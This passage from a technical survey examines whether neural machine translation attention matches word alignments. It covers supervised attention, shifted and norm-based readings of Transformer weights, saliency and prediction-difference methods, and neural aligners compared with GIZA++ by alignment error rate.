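Another way around the missing word is to take alignment out of the attention mechanism. Alkhouli, Bretschner and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment-Based Neural Machine Translation*, return to the structure of the HMM aligner. They write $b_i$ for the source position linked to target word $i$ and split the probability of a translation into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid b_1, \dots, b_i, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)\; p(b_i \mid b_1, \dots, b_{i-1}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x).$$

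The factor on the left is a lexical model, which predicts the word, and the factor on the right is an alignment model, which predicts the link. During translation, the decoder uses only the most probable alignment instead of summing over all of them. Each model is a separate neural network. The alignment network predicts the jump from the previous source position to the new one, given the last few target words and a window of source words around the previous position. The lexical network receives the same target words and a window of source words around the new position.

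Like attention, the alignment network has no access to the next word. In the example above, it might give a probability of 0.50 to the position of *a* and 0.30 to that of *tomorrow*. The decoder tries both positions. If the lexical network gives *morgen* a probability of 0.01 at *a* and 0.80 at *tomorrow*, the products are 0.005 and 0.24, so *morgen* is linked to *tomorrow*. An attention model would instead have mixed the two encoder states in proportion to their weights before considering any particular word.

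Alkhouli and colleagues also give practical reasons for the separation. They can train the two networks separately, choose how much weight each one gets, and keep alignment mistakes from spreading into the word predictions. The drawback is that every target word must then have exactly one source position. A word with several links keeps the middle one, and an unaligned word takes the position of its nearest aligned neighbour, as in the method of Liu and colleagues.

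They trained the networks on GIZA++ links, then used the trained networks to produce new links for further training. They report that their system translated better than an attention model on German–English talks and on a Chinese–English task. This is evidence that a neural model doesn't have to spread its weight softly to translate well. However, the windows still supply some context, and an object several words from its verb could fall outside them.

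### Did closer alignment improve the translations?

Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that alignment is only "loosely related" to translation, but add that substantial improvements in alignment usually bring better translations. Their results and those of Cheng and colleagues fit this. However, supervising attention changes the training of the whole network, so the translation gains could come from something other than better attention weights.

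Mi and colleagues ran the most informative comparisons. They divided the network into an alignment part, which is everything before the decoder state, and a translation part, which predicts the word from that state. They then trained the parts in different orders and with links from different aligners.

| Training | Source of the links | F1 of the attention | (TER − BLEU)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | – | 45.76 | 14.24 |
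| Alignment, then translation with the alignment part frozen | GIZA++, one direction | 47.44 | 20.40 |
| Alignment, then both together | GIZA++, one direction | 51.21 | 13.87 |
| Both together | GIZA++, one direction | 50.97 | 13.36 |
| Both together | GIZA++, both directions merged | 50.91 | 13.96 |
| Both together | Aligner trained on hand-aligned text | 49.25 | 13.24 |
| Both together, with smoothing | Aligner trained on hand-aligned text | 51.94 | 13.04 |

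The frozen model aligned better than the baseline but translated far worse, at 20.40 against 14.24, so better alignment is not enough for better translation. The result supports little more than that, because freezing the alignment part also froze the encoder. The translation part had to work with encoder states that were trained to predict links and never adjusted for choosing words.

In the same experiment, training for alignment alone gave an F1 of 47.87, lower than the 50.97 from training for alignment and translation together. This may be because a model that has learned to translate is better at predicting the next word, and therefore which source word to link it to, which is consistent with the missing-word diagnosis.

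If accurate links were what helped, better aligners should produce better translations. The merged GIZA++ links and the aligner trained on hand-aligned text are both more accurate than GIZA++ in one direction, yet the three translation scores were 13.96, 13.24 and 13.36, and Mi and colleagues do not consider the differences significant. However, the attention of the three models was about equally accurate, with F1 between 49.25 and 50.97, so the experiment can't show what more accurate weights would have done. The results do suggest caution about the size of the gains, because the model with merged links improved on the baseline by only 0.28, less than the 0.72 between the best and worst of the three scores.

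Peter and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own aligner. They trained on parliamentary text and tested on talks:

| Model | AER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Supervised with GIZA++ links | 29.8 | 18.4 |
| Supervised with links from the target-word model | 28.5 | 18.8 |

Here the better links lowered AER slightly, and BLEU rose slightly too. The causal account predicts this order, but a 0.4 BLEU difference between two training runs could easily be chance.

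They also degraded the weights directly by adding random noise to the attention parameters of trained models, and measured BLEU and AER as the noise increased. Small amounts did no harm, but as the noise grew further, the two scores worsened almost in step, with a correlation of 0.995 on the parliamentary data and 0.992 on the talks. This shows that a trained model depends on its attention, but not that moving the weights closer to human alignments than training left them would help, since almost any damage to a component the decoder relies on would worsen both scores.

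Better alignments can also raise BLEU without improving the model's choice of words. Cheng and colleagues used the weights to replace unknown words, as did Mi and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues used them to replace placeholders with the original numbers and product codes. More accurate weights make these replacements more accurate. This benefits a translation system and may partly explain why product titles gained more than talks, but it is little evidence that attention matching an alignment gives the decoder a better context vector.

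Part of Mi and colleagues' reported gain also comes from longer translations. BLEU multiplies a score for word overlap by a brevity penalty, which falls below 1 when translations are shorter than the references. On their 2006 test set, the penalty was 0.96 for the best supervised model and 0.92 for the baseline. Dividing it out gives an overlap score of 38.5 with supervision and 38.7 without, so practically all of the 1.4 BLEU gain came from length. Length also explains most of the gain on news text, but none of it on web text. Supervision may have made the model leave out fewer source words, which would be a benefit of better alignment, but Mi and colleagues did not count omissions.

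Liu and colleagues themselves offer the main rival explanation, which is that the penalty on the attention weights gives the encoder a stronger training signal than the translation loss alone. A network learns by passing correction signals backwards from its output, and these tend to shrink on the way, so the layers furthest from the output learn slowly. The penalty enters in the middle of the network, close to the encoder. Researchers had already added training signals in the middle of image-recognition networks for the same reason, although those networks had no alignments to learn.

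The training curves are consistent with this explanation. The supervised model was well ahead early in training and its scores were steadier, while plain attention peaked after 150,000 updates and then fluctuated. The larger gain on the small data set also fits, since an additional signal helps most when there is little data. But an aligner's links would also speed up learning if they helped because they were correct, so the curves cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

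The signal could help both because of where it enters the network and because the links are mostly correct. Ghader and Monz explain the mixed results differently, arguing that a model trained to match alignments handles nouns better but loses context for verbs. Later researchers applied the penalty to a single attention head of a Transformer, so the other heads can still collect such context.

Training a model with the same penalty on deliberately poor links, such as links that follow the diagonal, would separate the explanations better than any of these comparisons. If this model gained nearly as much as one trained with GIZA++ links, the benefit would come mostly from the additional signal. If its translations got worse, the accuracy of the links would matter. None of the groups that proposed supervised attention in 2016 reported such a test.

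## Whether the mismatch lies in the model or in how the weights are read

Most of the error rates for attention so far come from linking each target word to the source word with the highest weight at the step that produces it. If this method is at fault, a model could contain the correct word correspondences and still have a poor alignment score. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) argue in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* that translation models do learn interpretable word alignments, but that only a suitable method of interpretation reveals them.

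Researchers can test whether the mismatch lies in how the weights are read by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only how they extract alignments from it. If the alignment error rate (AER) then falls, the model must already have contained the information.

Most of these tests use the Transformer, for which the usual way of reading alignments from the weights works especially badly. A recurrent model like Bahdanau's computes one row of weights for each target word, but a Transformer decoder computes one for every head in every layer. A decoder usually has six layers, so with eight heads in each it computes 48 rows per target word. Researchers usually pick a layer and average its heads. Ding and colleagues used the last layer, and their Transformer had an AER of 53.4 (on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better) from German into English on the RWTH sentences, compared with 42.8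 for a recurrent model and 21.0 for GIZA++.

### Weights on encoder states instead of words

Each encoder state carries information about neighbouring words as well as the word at its own position. If this mixing causes the mismatch, a decoder that attends directly to word embeddings should have attention weights closer to the word alignments.

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, built such a model by removing the encoder from a Transformer. The decoder attended to the sum of each source word's embedding and a vector for its position, neither of which depends on the other words in the sentence. They ran forced decoding and added up the weights of all the heads in a layer. Besides linking each target word to its highest-weighted source word, they linked each source word to the target word that gave it the most weight. The fourth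 layer had the best alignments, so they compared the models there:

| | AER with encoder | AER without encoder | BLEU with encoder | BLEU without encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 43 | 41 | 32.6 | 29.5 |
| Chinese–English | 43 | 46 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The alignments became slightly better for German–English and slightly worse for Chinese–English. Differences of two or three points could easily be chance variation between training runs.

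The experiment also changes the model itself, not only how its weights are read. Without an encoder, the source vectors contain no context, so the decoder has to collect it through cross-attention, which gives it a new reason to spread its attention. Tang and colleagues found higher attention entropy in every layer of the encoder-free model than in the ordinary Transformer. Removing the mixing may therefore have brought the weights closer to the right words while increasing the context gathering that Ghader and Monz describe. The scores do not separate the two effects, but they give little support to the idea that encoder states account for an AER above 40.

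### Weights that belong to the word just read

A row of weights could also belong to the word the decoder has just read instead of the one it is writing. Take the German *Ich habe einen Termin* and its translation *I have an appointment*, which align one to one and in the same order. Suppose a model computes these weights:

| Word read | Word written | Ich | habe | einen | Termin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
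| start marker | I | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| I | have | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| have | an | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| an | appointment | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| appointment | end marker | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The usual method assigns each row of weights to the word the model writes at that step. It links *I* to *Termin*, *have* to *Ich*, *an* to *habe* and *appointment* to *einen*. All four links are wrong, so AER is 100. Assigning each row of the same weights to the word the model reads at that step skips the first row and uses the last. This links *I* to *Ich*, *have* to *habe*, *an* to *einen* and *appointment* to *Termin*, for an AER of 0.

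*Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied this shifted reading to Transformers for two reasons. First, the decoder state at step $i$ has just taken in $y_{i-1}$, so in the lower layers it probably represents that word better than the word the model is about to predict. Second, the attention weights can depend on a target word one step after the model produces it, because the word is then part of the decoder's input. Peter and colleagues had to add the target word to the attention network and retrain it to get this dependence, whereas the shifted reading works with the ordinary model.

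Chen and colleagues write that all previous work had used attention weights from the step that outputs the target word, although Luong and colleagues had already assigned some weights to the input word in 2015.

The table gives AER after merging the links from both translation directions.

| Language paired with English | Usual reading | Shifted reading | fast-align | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
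| German | 28.1 | 17.9 | 25.7 | 17.8 |
| French | 16.0 | 6.6 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| Romanian | 30.9 | 23.9 | 31.8 | 26.0 |
| Chinese | 28.9 | 20.2 | – | 18.5 |

The shift lowers AER by 7 to 10 points in all four language pairs. Plain attention weights reach about the same AER as GIZA++ for German and French, do better for Romanian, which had the least training data, and do a little worse for Chinese. Merging hides some of the remaining gap. In the Chinese-to-English direction alone, the shift lowers AER from 36.9 to 28.1, only about half the way to GIZA++'s 19.6.

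Chen and colleagues also used the merged links from the shifted reading to train a small additional attention module, with the translation model frozen. The module's AER was 15.4 for German and 17.2 for Chinese, both lower than GIZA++'s. All of its training links came from the translation models, not from a statistical aligner.

They checked their first reason for the shift without using alignments. For each decoder layer, they trained a small network to turn the decoder state into a word embedding, then looked for the nearest embedding among the words of the same sentence. With a non-linear network, they could identify more than 98% of the words just read from every layer, but only 83.5% of the words about to be written from even the best layer. In the bottom layers, the word just read was easy to identify and the word about to be written was hard to identify, whichever network they used.

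The weights in the upper layers, however, belong to the next word. In a German–English Transformer at the end of training, the third layer gave the best alignments for the word being read, and the fifth layer gave the best alignments for the word being written. The fourth layer switched during training from aligning the word being read to aligning the word being written. A Transformer therefore seems to attend to the source for both words at the same step, so shifting all its weights equally would be as wrong as not shifting them.

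None of this explains the off-by-one pattern in the German–English model of *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. The shifted reading seems an obvious candidate, but Chen and colleagues tested only Transformers, and the 2017 model was recurrent. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model can learn such a pattern when recurrent or self-attentional connections pass information to neighbouring encoder states, but they did not test this. Either explanation would also have to account for why the other five Edinburgh models, which had the same general design, had match scores above 70%.

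The two explanations predict different weights only when the word order changes between languages. In a sentence like *Ich habe einen Termin*, a delay of one target word and a displacement of one source word look the same on a heatmap. When a model writes *tomorrow* at the end of *I have a dentist's appointment tomorrow*, a delay would put the weight on *Zahnarzttermin*, which belongs to the previous word. A displacement would put it next to *morgen*, on *ja* or *einen*. It would be easy to test both readings of the 2017 model's weights on such sentences, but none of these studies does so.

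### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that a weight is only half of what a source position contributes. In a Transformer, each head first transforms the encoder state $h_j$ into a new vector and then multiplies this vector by the weight. The output of the head is

$$o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad f(h) = (h W^V + b^V)\, W^O,$$

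where $W^V$, $W^O$ and $b^V$ are learned. The scores behind the weights use other learned matrices, so a large weight can multiply a short vector. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length (norm) of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(h_j)\|$. For a whole layer, they add the vectors of all the heads before taking the length:

$$\Big\| \sum_{m} \alpha_{ij}^{(m)} f^{(m)}(h_j) \Big\|,$$

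where $m$ numbers the heads. If two heads contribute vectors that point in opposite directions, this sum reflects that they cancel out.

Suppose a head gives source word 1 a weight of 0.60 and source word 2 a weight of 0.30, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 2.0. Multiplying each weight by the vector's length gives contributions of 0.30 and 0.60. The weights would link the target word to source word 1, but source word 2 contributes twice as much.

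Kobayashi and colleagues trained five German–English Transformers from different random starting values and averaged their AER on the RWTH sentences. The models had six layers with four heads each. The table gives the AER for the layer with the best alignments.

| | Read for the word written | Read for the word just read |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms | 41.4 | 25.0 |

The shift alone lowers AER by 17.9 points. Using norms lowers it by 6.3 points under the usual reading and by 4.8 under the shifted one. Together, the two changes bring the Transformer's AER below fast-align's 28.4 but not down to GIZA++'s 21.0.

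The norms also give results that vary less across runs. Under the shifted reading, the standard deviation across the five runs was 3.7 points for weights and 1.5 for norms. With eight heads per layer, it was 8.9 for weights and 1.9 for norms, and AER fell from 38.7 to 26.3. Comparing weights from only one or two models, as Tang and colleagues did for models with and without an encoder, can therefore mislead.

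Part of the gain from norms depends on how Kobayashi and colleagues scored the links. Attention often puts a heavy weight on the marker at the end of the source sentence, whose transformed vector is short. They treated a target word linked to this marker as unaligned, and suggest that earlier studies probably removed the marker before choosing the highest weight. If so, some of the improvement might come from ignoring the marker. The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest this, since their shifted weights reached 20.9 from German into English without norms, but their models and training settings were different, so the comparison is rough.

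### Differences between layers and heads

Zenkel and colleagues observe that multiple layers and heads improve translation but make it harder to determine which source words matter most for a target word. *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of layer matters. Li, Li and colleagues use a six-layer Transformer and, as usual, assign the weights at each step to the word the decoder is producing. The table compares their German-to-English AER with Chen and colleagues' AER when the weights are assigned to the decoder's input word instead. The two columns come from different models, but both use the RWTH sentences.

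| Decoder layer | Li and colleagues, word written | Chen and colleagues, word read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 56.7 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| 6 | 94.0 | 81.5 |

An AER of 94.0 means that the last layer's highest weight is almost never on the linked word. Even the fourth layer, whose weights best match the word being written, does no better than a simple count of which words occur together. Li and colleagues linked each target word to a source word using pointwise mutual information, which measures how unusually often two words occur together in the training text. This gave an AER of 53.0 without a translation model. They suggest, without testing it, that the upper layers capture relations between phrases or larger units of meaning. Chen and colleagues suggest, also without a test, that once the fifth layer has found the source word,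 the sixth can collect other information.

The best layer varies between studies. When attention is read for the word being written, it is the fourth in Li and colleagues' German–English model and the fourth or fifth in Kobayashi and colleagues' models. Chen and colleagues used the fifth, following earlier work, and their German–English AER was 33.3, more than 20 points lower than Li and colleagues' best. So AER can differ by 20 points between Transformers whose weights are read in nearly the same way, and a correction tested on a model with a high AER has more error to remove.

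Averaging all the layers avoids choosing one but produces worse alignments. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, averaging raised the alignment error rate (AER) from 33.3 to 40.9 for the usual reading and from 20.9 to 54.7 for the shifted reading. The average combines layers that align different words.

Heads vary too. Kobayashi and colleagues took the head with the longest weighted vectors on average and used it to align the word the decoder had just read. Its AER was between 23.6 and 25.7 in four of their five runs, about as good as the best whole layer, but 77.5 in the fifth. When they used the layer with the longest vectors to align the word being written, its AER was 83.0, and they leave the reason to future work. The likely reason is that the average length doesn't depend on which word is being aligned, so this is the same early layer that aligns the word just read, scored against the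 wrong word.

### Prediction difference

Two other methods ignore the weights and ask how much each source word affects the model's prediction. Li and colleagues measure the effect of removing a source word:

1. Run the model with forced decoding and note the probability it gives to the target word $y_i$.
2. Replace the embedding of one source word $x_j$ with zeros and run the model again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first.
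4. Repeat this for every source word, and link $y_i$ to the one with the largest difference.

In symbols, the relevance of $x_j$ to $y_i$ is

$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{(j,0)}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier target words and $x_{(j,0)}$ for the source sentence with word $j$ zeroed out. If the probability of *tomorrow* is 0.70 with the full sentence, 0.05 without *morgen* and 0.68 without *habe*, the relevance is 0.65 for *morgen* and 0.02 for *habe*. A negative value means that the source word made the target word less likely.

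Replacing a word with a zero vector is a crude way of removing it, so Li and colleagues also tried substituting random source words and averaging the results. With 50 substitutes, AER for Chinese–English was 41.73, compared with 41.77 for the zero vector, which takes much less computation.

They tested prediction difference only on Transformers. From Chinese into English, its AER was 41.8, compared with 45.2 for the attention weights of the best layer and 36.6 for fast-align. From German into English, the figures were 42.8, 54.0 and 26.6. On their own German–English model, Chen and colleagues got 38.1 with the same method, worse than the 33.3 they got from the attention weights. The method therefore improves on badly aligned weights, but not necessarily on weights from a well-chosen layer.

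Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to target words that depend mostly on the translation so far. They measured the relevance of earlier target words in the same way, by zeroing them out, and sorted the target words by whether a source word or an earlier target word had the larger effect. About 30% depended more on an earlier target word, and on these prediction difference had an AER of 63.3 for Chinese–English and 65.2 for German–English. On the other 70%, its AER was 33.0 and 33.9, compared with 31.0 and 22.6 for Fast-align. The explanation therefore nearly accounts for the gap between the two methods in Chinese–English but not in German–English.

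Li and colleagues also tested the method without forced decoding, on 200 of the model's own Chinese-to-English translations, which people aligned by hand. Prediction difference had an AER of 20.4 and fast-align 25.2. Li and colleagues caution that these figures cannot be compared with those for the reference translations, because the sentences differ. But the ranking of the two methods reversed, which suggests that tests on reference translations underestimate how well the model's predictions follow word correspondences.

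### Saliency

Ding and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effect of a source word, without removing it. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the probability of the target word $y_i$.
2. Compute the gradient of this probability with respect to the embedding of a source word, which tells how the probability would respond to a tiny change in each number of the embedding.
3. Multiply each number in the embedding by its gradient and add up the products. The sum is the word's saliency.
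4. Repeat this for every source word, and link $y_i$ to the one with the highest saliency.

If $w_j$ is the embedding of source word $j$, its saliency is

$$\psi(x_j, y_i) = \frac{\partial p(y_i \mid x)}{\partial w_j} \cdot w_j.$$

An embedding of (2, −1) with a gradient of (0.3, 0.1) has a saliency of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The sign shows whether the word makes the prediction more or less likely. A 2016 measure by Jiwei Li and others loses this distinction because it averages the absolute values of the gradients. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the German *nur* ("only") has a strong negative effect on the English *should*. The 2016 measure gives *nur* a high score for *should*, although the reference translation leaves *nur* out.

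A gradient describes only tiny changes, and a Transformer's predictions can change sharply over short distances. Ding and colleagues therefore use a technique called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings, computes the saliency, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. From German into English, they had these error rates:

| Model | Attention weights | Saliency without noise | Saliency with SmoothGrad |
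|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

The convolutional model computes its states from a window of neighbouring words. For this model, saliency with SmoothGrad is slightly better than fast-align's 28.4. For the other two models, saliency without noise is worse than attention, and much worse for the Transformer. Smoothing the attention weights in the same way made them worse in most cases, so the noise alone does not explain the improvement.

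The comparison is unfair to attention in the Transformer, because Ding and colleagues used the weights of the last layer. Chen and colleagues got an alignment error rate of 33.3% from the fifth layer, which is lower than the 36.4% for saliency. The gain from saliency is more convincing for the recurrent model, which has no such choice of layer. Ding and colleagues attribute the relatively high error of its attention weights, compared with the 37% that Ghader and Monz reported, largely to splitting words into subwords.

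### How much of the gap comes from the reading

The table shows what share of the gap to GIZA++ each correction closes for German-to-English translation. Where a study has no GIZA++ score, the calculation uses 21.0, the score Ding and colleagues quote.

| Correction | Study | AER before | AER after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder | Tang and colleagues | 43 | 41 | 9% |
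| Norms | Kobayashi and colleagues | 47.7 | 41.4 | 24% |
| Prediction difference | Li and colleagues | 54.0 | 42.8 | 34% |
| Saliency, recurrent | Ding and colleagues | 42.8 | 31.4 | 52% |
| Saliency, Transformer | Ding and colleagues | 53.4 | 36.4 | 52% |
| Shift | Kobayashi and colleagues | 47.7 | 29.8 | 67% |
| Shift and norms | Kobayashi and colleagues | 47.7 | 25.0 | 85% |
| Shift | Chen and colleagues | 33.3 | 20.9 | 86% |

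The shares are rough, since the models and starting points differ, but their order is probably right. For Transformers, most of the mismatch on this test comes from reading a layer's weights for the wrong word. There is less evidence for recurrent models. None of these studies applied the shifted reading or the norms to a recurrent model, so saliency's share of about half is the best available estimate. The large Chinese–English gap that Tu, Cheng and Liu's groups measured in recurrent models is still unexplained, because none of these studies tried another way of reading those weights.

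One objection to all of these results is that researchers chose how to read the weights based on agreement with human links. Kobayashi and colleagues had 24 candidates, from six layers, two ways of assigning the rows and two measures, and they report the best layer on the test sentences. Picking the best of 24 scores biases the result slightly upward. Ding and colleagues likewise set the amount of noise using 30 of the German–English test sentences.

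However, selection cannot explain scores this low. Choosing the highest weight in a row involves no training, so it cannot add correspondences that the model lacks. Most candidates have an AER above 50, so one is very unlikely to fall to 21 by chance, and the shift is even less likely to help by chance in all four of Chen and colleagues' language pairs.

Some of the choices also did not need human links. Chen and colleagues trained a model in each direction, compared the links from every pair of layers, and chose the pair that agreed best. This was the third layer in both models, and comparison with the human links later confirmed that it was the best one. The same method also chose the third layer for the other language pairs they tested. In Kobayashi and colleagues' models, the layer with the longest weighted vectors had the lowest AER for the word being read. The experiment that recovered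 words from decoder states supports the shift without reference to alignment.

A method that needs its own training calls for more caution, because it may learn alignments from its training data that the translation model does not encode. Li and colleagues also trained an alignment model with about a million parameters on top of a frozen Transformer, using links from fast-align. Its AER for Chinese–English was 38.9, better than prediction difference. To check whether this result came only from the fast-align links, they trained the same alignment model on Transformers of different depths. AER was 54.5 with one layer and 38.4 with four, so the Transformer's states must have contributed. On the Transformer's own translations, though, the alignment model had an AER of 29.8, worse than prediction difference's 20.4, and Li and colleagues warn that it is biased towards fast-align.

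A way of reading the weights that was chosen for its agreement with human links is good evidence that a model contains word correspondences, but poor evidence about whether the model also uses other words, because the choice favours readings that leave those words out. The layers that do worst on AER might be the ones that collect the context Ghader and Monz describe. An alignment error can also come from the model, the saliency method or ambiguity in the human links, and Ding and colleagues could not separate these sources. They advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods and suggest simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

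In Li and colleagues' translation *Zheng He is a world famous navigator*, for example, annotators leave *a* unaligned because Chinese has no corresponding word. Prediction difference links *a* to the source word for *navigator*, which counts as an error, although the earlier English word *is* has a larger effect on *a* than any source word does. Leaving *a* unlinked would improve the score, but it would not show that the model relied on *is*.

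## Whether attention can replace a word aligner

Someone who only needs good links can ignore how a model uses its attention. Neural systems translate without word alignments, but people still need alignments for other jobs. If a web page sets *dentist's appointment* in bold, the German page should set *Zahnarzttermin* in bold, and the program that places the tags has to find that word. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2020) called this transfer of annotations the most important use of word alignment at the time. A translation model could in principle write the tags itself, but its training text normally has no tags to learn from. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) mentions other uses, such as extracting bilingual dictionaries, keeping to a client's terminology and showing readers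 which words correspond.

Some of these jobs, such as placing bold tags, can be done once the translation is finished and both complete sentences are available. But a system that enforces terminology during translation has to detect that the model is about to translate *appointment* before the next German word is generated. Attention has an advantage here, because GIZA++ aligns finished sentence pairs.

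### Training one head to align

The supervised attention of 2016 put its penalty on a recurrent model's only set of weights. A Transformer has many heads, so Garg and colleagues trained one of them to align and left the others free to collect context. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary Transformer that translates in both directions, and average the weights of the heads in its second-to-last decoder layer. This layer gave the best alignments in all three language pairs they tested.
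2. Turn these weights into links.
3. Train the model again with a cross-entropy penalty on one head of that layer, which they picked arbitrarily. Target words without a link add nothing to the penalty.
4. For each sentence pair, run the decoder twice. In one run, each state has access only to the earlier target words, and the model learns to translate. In the other, each state has access to the whole translation, and the head learns to align.

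As in the 2016 work, training adds the penalty to the translation loss, here with $\lambda = 0.05$. Peter and colleagues found that the network passed the target word to the decoder through the weights. That shortcut does not help the network here, because the run with the whole translation does not have to predict any words.

Garg and colleagues also tried GIZA++ links in place of the model's own. The table gives the AERs.

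| Model | German–English | Romanian–English | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best layer | 32.6 | 33.4 | 17.0 |
| One head, trained on the model's own links | 25.4 | 30.7 | 12.6 |
| The same, with the whole translation | 20.2 | 26.0 | 7.7 |
| The same, trained on GIZA++ links | 16.0 | 23.1 | 4.6 |
| GIZA++ | 18.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 |

The head learned better alignments than the ones it trained on. One reason may be that the training links were few but mostly right. In a larger English–German experiment, the links that the model supplied for training had a precision of 94.2% and a recall of 29.6% after merging. Without GIZA++'s links, though, the head beat GIZA++ only for Romanian, which had the least training data. For the other two pairs, the best neural aligner still needed GIZA++'s links.

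The GIZA++ scores in the table are also harder to beat than those in most earlier comparisons, because Garg and colleagues ran GIZA++ on subwords, which lowered its German–English AER from 21.4 to 18.9. Peter and colleagues' AER of 19.0 is well below the word-based GIZA++ score but about equal to the subword one.

Part of the best model's lead over GIZA++ comes from pronouns. In one test sentence it linked *them* to *Voraussetzungen* ("criteria"), and in another it linked *you* to *Haus* ("house"), which in the European Parliament is a way of addressing the members. The human annotations support both links, but GIZA++ misses them. Garg and colleagues suspect this is because GIZA++ relies on how often words occur together, while such links require context.

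The larger experiment also measured translation quality, on news text with 5.2 million training pairs. From German into English, AER fell from 66.8 for the ordinary model to 17.5 for the best one, and BLEU stayed at 33.1. From English into German, AER fell from 66.5 to 19.8, and BLEU went from 28.7 to 28.8. A user can thus get alignments without losing translation quality. The result is also relevant to the claim that better alignment improves translation, because AER fell by more than 45 points here without a gain in translation quality. A penalty on a single head may be too local to help the rest of the network, or large training sets may leave little room for improvement.

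Under ordinary training, the alignments improved at first and then got worse. The English–German model's AER rose from a low of 42.7 in the fifth pass over the training data to 66.5 in the finished model. Garg and colleagues suggest taking the links from an earlier stage of training, but they had no separate set of hand-aligned sentences with which to choose that stage fairly.

### A layer that can only use the source

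In an ordinary Transformer decoder layer, a skip connection carries the decoder state past the attention and adds it to the result. The model can therefore predict an easy word, such as *to* after *I would like*, from the English alone, wherever its attention weight falls. In 2019, Zenkel and colleagues put an extra attention layer with a single head on top of a trained Transformer and left out this connection. The extra layer predicts each target word a second time, from its context vector $c_i$ alone:

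$$p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W c_i).$$

To predict well, the layer has to put its attention weight on source positions that help identify the word. It trains on ordinary sentence pairs without alignment links, while the Transformer's parameters stay fixed. Afterwards the program discards the layer's predictions and keeps only its attention weights.

On the German–English test, after merging the alignments from both translation directions, averaging all of the Transformer's attention gave an AER of 50.9. The extra layer lowered it to 27.1, about the same as fast-align's 27.0. The layer did best when each source vector was the average of the word's embedding and its encoder state. AER was 31.4 with embeddings alone and 28.6 with encoder states alone, so information about the word and its context both helped.

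The layer still chooses its weights before it has the target word. Zenkel and colleagues dealt with this at test time, when the translation is available. They treat the weights for target word $i$ as adjustable numbers, keep everything else in the network fixed, and change the weights by gradient descent so that the actual target word becomes more probable:

$$A_i \leftarrow A_i + \eta\, \nabla_{A_i} \log p(y_i \mid A_i).$$

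They take three steps with $\eta = 1$. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, and negative ones count as zero. Suppose the layer gives *a* a weight of 0.50 and *tomorrow* a weight of 0.30, and the actual word is *morgen*. Increasing the weight on *tomorrow* or decreasing the weight on *a* would make *morgen* more probable. If the gradients are 0.35 for *tomorrow* and −0.25 for *a*, one step changes their weights to 0.65 and 0.25, which correctly links *morgen* to *tomorrow*.

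This optimisation lowered the merged AER to 21.2, compared with 21.4 for GIZA++ on whole words. Starting from random weights, the same three steps ended at 61.3, so the procedure needs a rough alignment to correct. The adjusted weights also differ from the ones the network computed. They show which source vectors would make a given word most probable, which is closer to what the IBM models calculate than to what a decoder does when it translates.

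### Beating GIZA++ without its links

Zenkel and colleagues' 2020 system combines the extra layer with Garg's use of the whole translation and adds two ideas from statistical alignment.

Neighbouring words tend to align to neighbouring words, which is the assumption behind the HMM aligner. Zenkel and colleagues encourage this pattern with a penalty during training. They add up the weights in every two-by-two square of the attention grid and halve the sum. For each target word they take the square with the highest value, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that value. If two adjacent German words put all their weight on two adjacent English words, the value is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the penalty is 0. If the second word's weight is far away, the value is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. Training with this penalty lowered the layer's German–English alignment error rate (AER) in one direction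 from 34.2 to 27.8. The penalty worked only with random dropout of attention scores, because otherwise the network linked every target word to the same source word.

The other idea replaces the merging of two finished sets of links with a joint search. Zenkel and colleagues take one model for each translation direction and search for a single attention grid that makes the German words probable under one model and the English words probable under the other. This gave an AER of 17.9, compared with 19.6 when they merged the two models' links by the usual rules. Those rules can only choose among links that one of the models has proposed, whereas the joint search found the correct link between *übereinstimmend* and *proven*, which neither model had proposed.

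Finally, they used these links to train a new version of the extra layer that has access to the whole translation. This version reached 16.0 in a single direction, a better score than the links it was trained on, and it needs no optimisation at test time. The translation model itself doesn't change, so its translations stay the same. The extra layer adds less than 5% to the model's parameters.

The table compares the AERs after merging both directions.

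| System | Uses GIZA++ links | German–English | English–French | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
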